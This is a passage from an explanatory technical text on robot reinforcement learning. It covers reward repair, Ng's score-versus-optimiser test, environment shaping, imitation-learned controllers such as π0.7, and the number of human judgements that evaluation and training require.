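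In the drawer task, this cut the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and the robot stopped building wrong stacks. On the real arm, the repaired controllers opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful runs often nudge the neighbouring drawers.

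The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. Such a simulator can often measure success directly, and in the drawer task that measure worked about as well as the repaired reward. Re-rendering is most useful when a simulator has many tasks and nobody has written a success test for each. It can't help a robot that learns directly in a real kitchen, where no simulator can move the drawer back. For reward models in general, Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder failures, in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. Robometer's training already included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but if the instruction describes an unrelated task, a model can reject the video without checking which object the robot moved.

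## Telling whether the score or the controller is at fault

When a trained robot behaves badly, its engineer can rewrite the score or work on the optimiser. Andrew Ng teaches a test for choosing between them. The engineer takes a run in which a person controlled the robot well and scores it with the function the robot trained on. If the robot's own run scores better but is plainly worse, the score is wrong. If the person's run scores better, the score ranks the two runs correctly, and the optimiser has failed to find behaviour as good as the person's.

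Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, uses the example of an autonomous helicopter at Stanford. The engineers build a simulator, choose a cost function and run reinforcement learning in the simulator. The cost is the squared distance between where the helicopter is and where it should be. If the resulting controller flies much worse than a human pilot, Ng checks three possible causes in order:

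1. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault.
2. Otherwise, if the pilot's cost is lower than the controller's, the learning algorithm is at fault, because it has failed to minimise the cost.
3. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is at fault, because minimising it does not produce good flying.

The first check still matters when a trained neural network replaces the hand-built simulator. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a controller can exploit the network's errors and appear to earn a higher return than it really would.

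Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, applies the test to landing a helicopter with its engine off, and notes that the pilot's run only has to be better than the robot's, not the best possible. Ng also recommends repeating the comparison for many failures and counting the results. If the score is at fault in 95 per cent of them, even a perfect optimiser would remove only about 5 per cent of the failures.

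### Both results on the lane road

In the example of the 100-metre road with an obstacle, the human swerves around the obstacle. Comparing that run with the controller's can reveal a fault in either the score or the controller, depending on the weights given to progress, deviation and collision.

| Weights (w_p, w_d, w_c) | What the robot does | Robot's cost | Human's cost | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
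| 1, 20, 50 | Crashes | −10 | +20 | Score |
| 1, 10, 1,000 | Stays parked | 0 | −40 | Optimiser |

In the first row, the crash has a lower cost than the swerve, so the engineer has to change the weights. A better optimiser would only find the drive that stops at 50 metres, which has a cost of −50 and never arrives. In the second row, the swerve has the lower cost but the optimiser failed to find it, perhaps because most of its early attempts to drive ended in high-cost crashes.

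The score can also be wrong when the test gives the second result. With a deviation weight of 10, stopping at 50 metres still scores better than the swerve. If the engineer improves the optimiser, the car will stop there, and a second test will show that the score is at fault too. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test after each repair.

### When the test is inconclusive

The test needs two runs that people can confidently rank, and a single pair can mislead. A car that swerves properly on 99 out of 100 drives and crashes on the other has the same cost as a human driver on nearly every drive. The difference appears only in their average costs, about −30 for the car and −40 for a human who never crashes (with w_d = 10 and w_c = 1,000).

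The person may also have had information that the controller lacked. The lane car has to start its swerve 20 metres before the obstacle. If its camera can detect obstacles only 10 metres ahead, and their positions vary from road to road, no controller can reliably avoid them without swerving unnecessarily. A person looking through the windscreen would get a better score, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the optimiser was at fault. Having the person drive using only the car's camera would remove this advantage.

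Even when the test correctly identifies the fault, it doesn't show which repair is easiest. In Singh and colleagues' cabinet experiment, a person opening the door would have scored 1 under the simulator's success signal and the robot would usually have scored 0. The test would therefore have identified the optimiser as the problem, but changing the reward worked.

### Tasks that are easy to score and hard to control

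The test would often point to the optimiser in tasks where success is obvious but difficult to achieve. Todorov, in *What makes control hard?*, another set of slides, argues that the usual explanations for difficulty, such as many joints, nonlinear mechanics and noise, are not its root cause. An arm with all of these properties can still reach for a point in empty space using a one-line controller:

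u = k J(q)ᵀ(g − y)

Here y is the position of the hand, g is the target, q lists the joint angles, and k sets the strength of the push. The matrix J(q) describes how the hand moves when each joint moves. The controller only pushes the hand towards the target and leaves the path and speed to the natural damping of the joints. The LQR controller for the lane car does much the same when it steers the car back towards the lane centre.

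According to Todorov, control becomes hard when constraints prevent the robot from pushing straight towards the goal. Obstacles are one such constraint, and the lane car crashes if it heads straight for the end of the road. Another is that the robot may have no motor acting directly on what it needs to move, such as its own torso when it walks or an object it is handling. The third is contact, because the mechanics change abruptly whenever a foot or finger touches something. Kober and colleagues, by contrast, list the number of state dimensions as one of the main curses of robot learning. Todorov accepts that extra dimensions can make a hard problem harder.

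The slides recommend "intuitive cost functions", such as moving a humanoid's centre of mass forward with little effort, and leaving the details to numerical optimisation. The 27-term reward for standing up suggests that costs this simple often aren't enough on real hardware. If they were always enough, the score would rarely be the main obstacle.

Driving a small screw is an example of a task with an easy score and a hard control problem. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot to fit an electric screwdriver into the head of an M3 screw, whose thread is 3 millimetres wide. The screwdriver's tip must be positioned to within a millimetre, but it is 10 centimetres from the gripper, so a one-degree error in the gripper's angle moves the tip by 1.7 millimetres. The screw may also be tilted, and the most useful view comes from a camera on the other arm. The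 score is 1 if a person watching says the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 20 to 65 per cent, so about a third of attempts still failed even though the score was about as reliable as a score can be.

The robot started from π0.6, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. This large network takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs 50 motor commands at a time, enough for one second of movement. For each task, Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. They then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the model's commands in groups of ten.

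They also compared learning methods on plugging in an Ethernet cable, using the same amount of data and a reward only for success. Two earlier methods, which choose one command at a time, did not learn effectively. The difficult part of a task like this takes 250 to 1,000 commands, and the reward comes only after the last one. The new method chooses commands in groups of ten, so it has to identify which of 25 to 100 decisions led to success, which is much easier. It kept the starting model's high success rate and finished in half as many steps.

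The Event2Reward experiment did the opposite, keeping the learning settings fixed and changing the reward model. Crusher's team likewise replaced the cost function and left the planner unchanged, and the robot drove better. Improving the score and improving the optimiser have both produced large gains, so neither is the bottleneck in every task.

### The rest of the training setup

A good reward and a good learning algorithm can still produce a useless controller. In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue that the primary bottleneck in robot reinforcement learning is designing the whole training environment, which they call environment shaping. This covers the reward, what the controller observes, what its outputs mean, where runs start and when they end. Agrawal had earlier called task specification the main obstacle to general-purpose robots, but this paper assumes the task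 is already defined.

A simulator might store a walking robot's position and speed relative to the room. Engineers usually convert these into quantities the robot can use more easily, such as its speed relative to its own body and the direction of gravity. They also rarely let the controller set motor torques directly. In one simulated hand, the controller chooses a target angle for each joint, and a fixed formula computes the torque as 3 times the remaining error minus 0.1 times the joint's speed. The formula pushes each joint towards its target, so the controller has less to learn.

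Park and colleagues took three standard simulated tasks, removed one of these design choices at a time, and retrained the controller. They then tested every controller in an environment without any of the usual aids. Higher numbers are better, but the columns use different scales.

| What they removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
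| Reward shaping | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Processed actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Processed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early ending of failed runs | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

The humanoid kept 69 per cent of its score without reward shaping but scored 0 with raw observations. The hand needed reward shaping, but it also learned nothing if every run started from the same state. Some customary choices did not help, such as training the hand on varied goals. Training it on a single goal raised its score to 141,155, perhaps because the test also used a single goal.

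These choices also interact. Park and colleagues tried to improve setups one part at a time, replacing each part with its human-designed version. In all three tasks, some setups could be improved only by changing two or more parts at once. An engineer who adjusts only the reward could therefore wrongly conclude that no better reward exists.

Eureka, the program that had GPT-4 write reward code, was also used to design other parts of the four-legged robot's setup. The human-made design scored 0.973.

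| What GPT-4 designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.986 |
| Observations only | 0.967 |
| Actions only | 0.982 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| All three | No working code |

The lower half of the table is weak evidence about current models because GPT-4 is now several generations old. The upper half is more useful because it shows that a program could already write this reward slightly better than people had in 2024, once the rest of the setup was in place.

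These results count against the idea that reward shaping is the main obstacle, but they don't measure how hard it is to state the task. They also support part of the bottleneck claim. Park and colleagues note that practitioners mostly leave the learning algorithm at its default settings and spend their time on the environment. Slides for Park, Margolis and Agrawal's talk on *Position* call this "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

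Ng's test can't separate these causes. A person steering the humanoid well would outscore the controller trained on raw observations, so the test would lead the engineers to blame the optimiser. But the optimiser worked well once they changed the observations.

### Controllers that copy people

Many of the best-known robot controllers learned without a score. They start from recordings of people operating robots and learn to predict what the operator did next:

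maximise E[log π(a | o, c)]

Here a is the recorded action, o is what the robot observed, and c is the context, such as a written instruction. The formula has no reward term. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model it had trained on images and robot actions.

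People who favour this approach often say that data is the main limit. The internet has vast amounts of text but very few recordings of robot movements, and Park and colleagues also call this shortage the critical challenge for general robot models. Collecting recordings by remote control is slow because twice as much data takes twice as much human work.

Recent results support the data argument. The company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. If nothing else differed between the two models, the dataset raised the completion rate by 47 percentage points, more than most of the gains from better reward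 models described earlier.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a commercial service that takes the same approach, letting customers upload data from their own robots to adapt the company's models. But general robot control is still far from solved. The leading model on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, had a success rate of 36 per cent in December 2026, according to *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), from the Chinese news site 环球网.

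A controller that only copies people can't be expected to do much better than they do, and it may copy their hesitations and mistakes. In the Ethernet task, π0.6 often approached the port, backed away and tried again. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed and wiggled the connector in, which no demonstration had shown. Half of its insertions were faster than all of the human ones.

Vedder predicts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot learning will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. If so, data would be the main limit in the first stage, and the score could become a limit in the second.

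### Adding a reward to a copied controller

Physical Intelligence has already combined the two on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with a model trained largely on demonstrations and improved it at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People judged whether each run had succeeded, and the program turned each judgement into a reward:

- 0 at the last step of a successful run
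- −C at the last step of a failed run, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

The return is therefore higher for faster successes, and any success beats any failure if C is large enough. On the lane road, a ten-step swerve would get −9. A car that crashes on the sixth step would get −5 − C, and one that stays parked for all ten steps would get −9 − C. The crash scores higher than parking because both count as failures and the crash ends the episode sooner. This hardly matters for a robot folding shirts, but it would be a serious fault in a car.

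The next step is to work out which actions helped. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return still to come from the camera images. The program then calculates the advantage of an action over the next N steps:

advantage = rewards over N steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the network expects a run to need 40 more steps, so the value is −40. Ten steps later it expects 25 more. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, so the robot has saved five steps. If the network still expected 38 more steps, the advantage would be −8. The program labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. Sometimes an operator takes over during a run to correct a mistake, and the program always labels those corrections positive. The controller learns to imitate all the actions together with their labels, and it is given the label "positive"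 when the robot is working.

On the espresso task and the most varied laundry task, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, the team changed the robot's behaviour by changing the score. The starting controller often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team counted only collar-up folds as successes, and after two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

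The learning method mattered too. When Amin and colleagues applied two established alternatives to the same data, the robot folded far fewer shirts per hour with either one.

The system's listed limitations include the human work of labelling runs, correcting the robot and resetting the scene. For T-shirts and shorts, each round had 300 runs of up to 200 seconds each, or up to 17 hours of robot time. If a judgement takes ten seconds, judging all 300 takes 50 minutes. On these figures, scoring the runs takes much less time than carrying them out, although someone has to watch each run or its recording before judging it.

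Xu and colleagues' later screwdriving system improves π0.6, the model from which π∗0.6 was adapted, in a different way, but its reward also comes from a person. The operator also decides when the small network should take over from the large one and can correct the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models could automate some of this work. The robot would probably learn less well as a result, since the robot in the RoboReward experiment learned less well from the model's scores than from human ones.

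### A copied controller with quality labels

The strongest argument that robots can do without reinforcement learning comes from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a single general controller trained by imitation. It matched the separate versions of the older π∗0.6 that reinforcement learning had specialised for laundry, boxes and espresso, and it completed more tasks per hour on varied laundry and box building. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

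But training still used scores. The data included failed and clumsy runs, so people rated the quality of runs from 1 to 5 and marked the segments with mistakes. The model received these labels and the run's length as part of its context. To get good behaviour, the team asks for a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed close to that of the fastest recorded runs. Freeform Preference Learning, described earlier, similarly asks its controller for a run with high scores.

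Some of the recordings came from π∗0.6 during its reinforcement learning, so π0.7 was partly copying behaviour that an earlier model had learned from rewards. Park and colleagues had already argued in their slides that reinforcement learning could produce training data for general robot models.

Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the labels and another without the recordings of robots working on their own. Both did significantly worse than the full model on all the tasks they compared. This weakens π0.7 as a counterexample to the bottleneck claim, because it still needs people to say which runs were good, even though it doesn't need a reward function that an optimiser can query at every step.

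### How many judgements evaluation and training need

Developers need some way to judge even a purely copied controller, to find out whether it works. *Physical AI* adds that a robot has improved on its demonstrations only if the gains persist on independent test tasks and under physical disturbances. Imitation therefore doesn't avoid the scoring problem, but evaluation usually requires much less of the scoring method than training does.

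| System and task | Judgements for training | Judgements for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, each task | 400–1,000 | 50 per controller |
| Amin and colleagues, T-shirts and shorts | 600 over two rounds | Not stated |
| Amin and colleagues, boxes | 1,920 over two rounds | Not stated |

In Xu and colleagues' work, training took 8 to 20 times as many judgements as evaluating one controller. A person can easily judge 50 runs, so a team that trains only by imitation may never need an automatic score. Labelling the training data for quality can require far more judgements. Rating 10,000 hours of five-minute recordings for a model like π0.7 would take people 120,000 judgements.

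A judge used for training also has to be more robust than one used only for evaluation, because the optimiser can exploit its mistakes. An evaluator only has to judge the runs that the finished controller produces. The difference shrinks if a team tests hundreds of controllers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because this selection is itself a form of optimisation.

The number of judgements needed to compare two controllers depends on the difference between their success rates. About 15 runs of each controller are usually enough to distinguish a 20 per cent success rate from a 65 per cent one. Distinguishing 60 from 70 per cent takes about 350 runs of each for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. That is close to the number that Xu and colleagues used for training.

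Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. Suppose the lane car may crash at most once in 5 million drives, the rate used earlier to set its collision weight. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, its engineers would need about 15 million drives without a crash. A bumper switch could detect any crash, so the difficulty is collecting enough drives, and it is the same whether the car learned from a reward or by copying a person.
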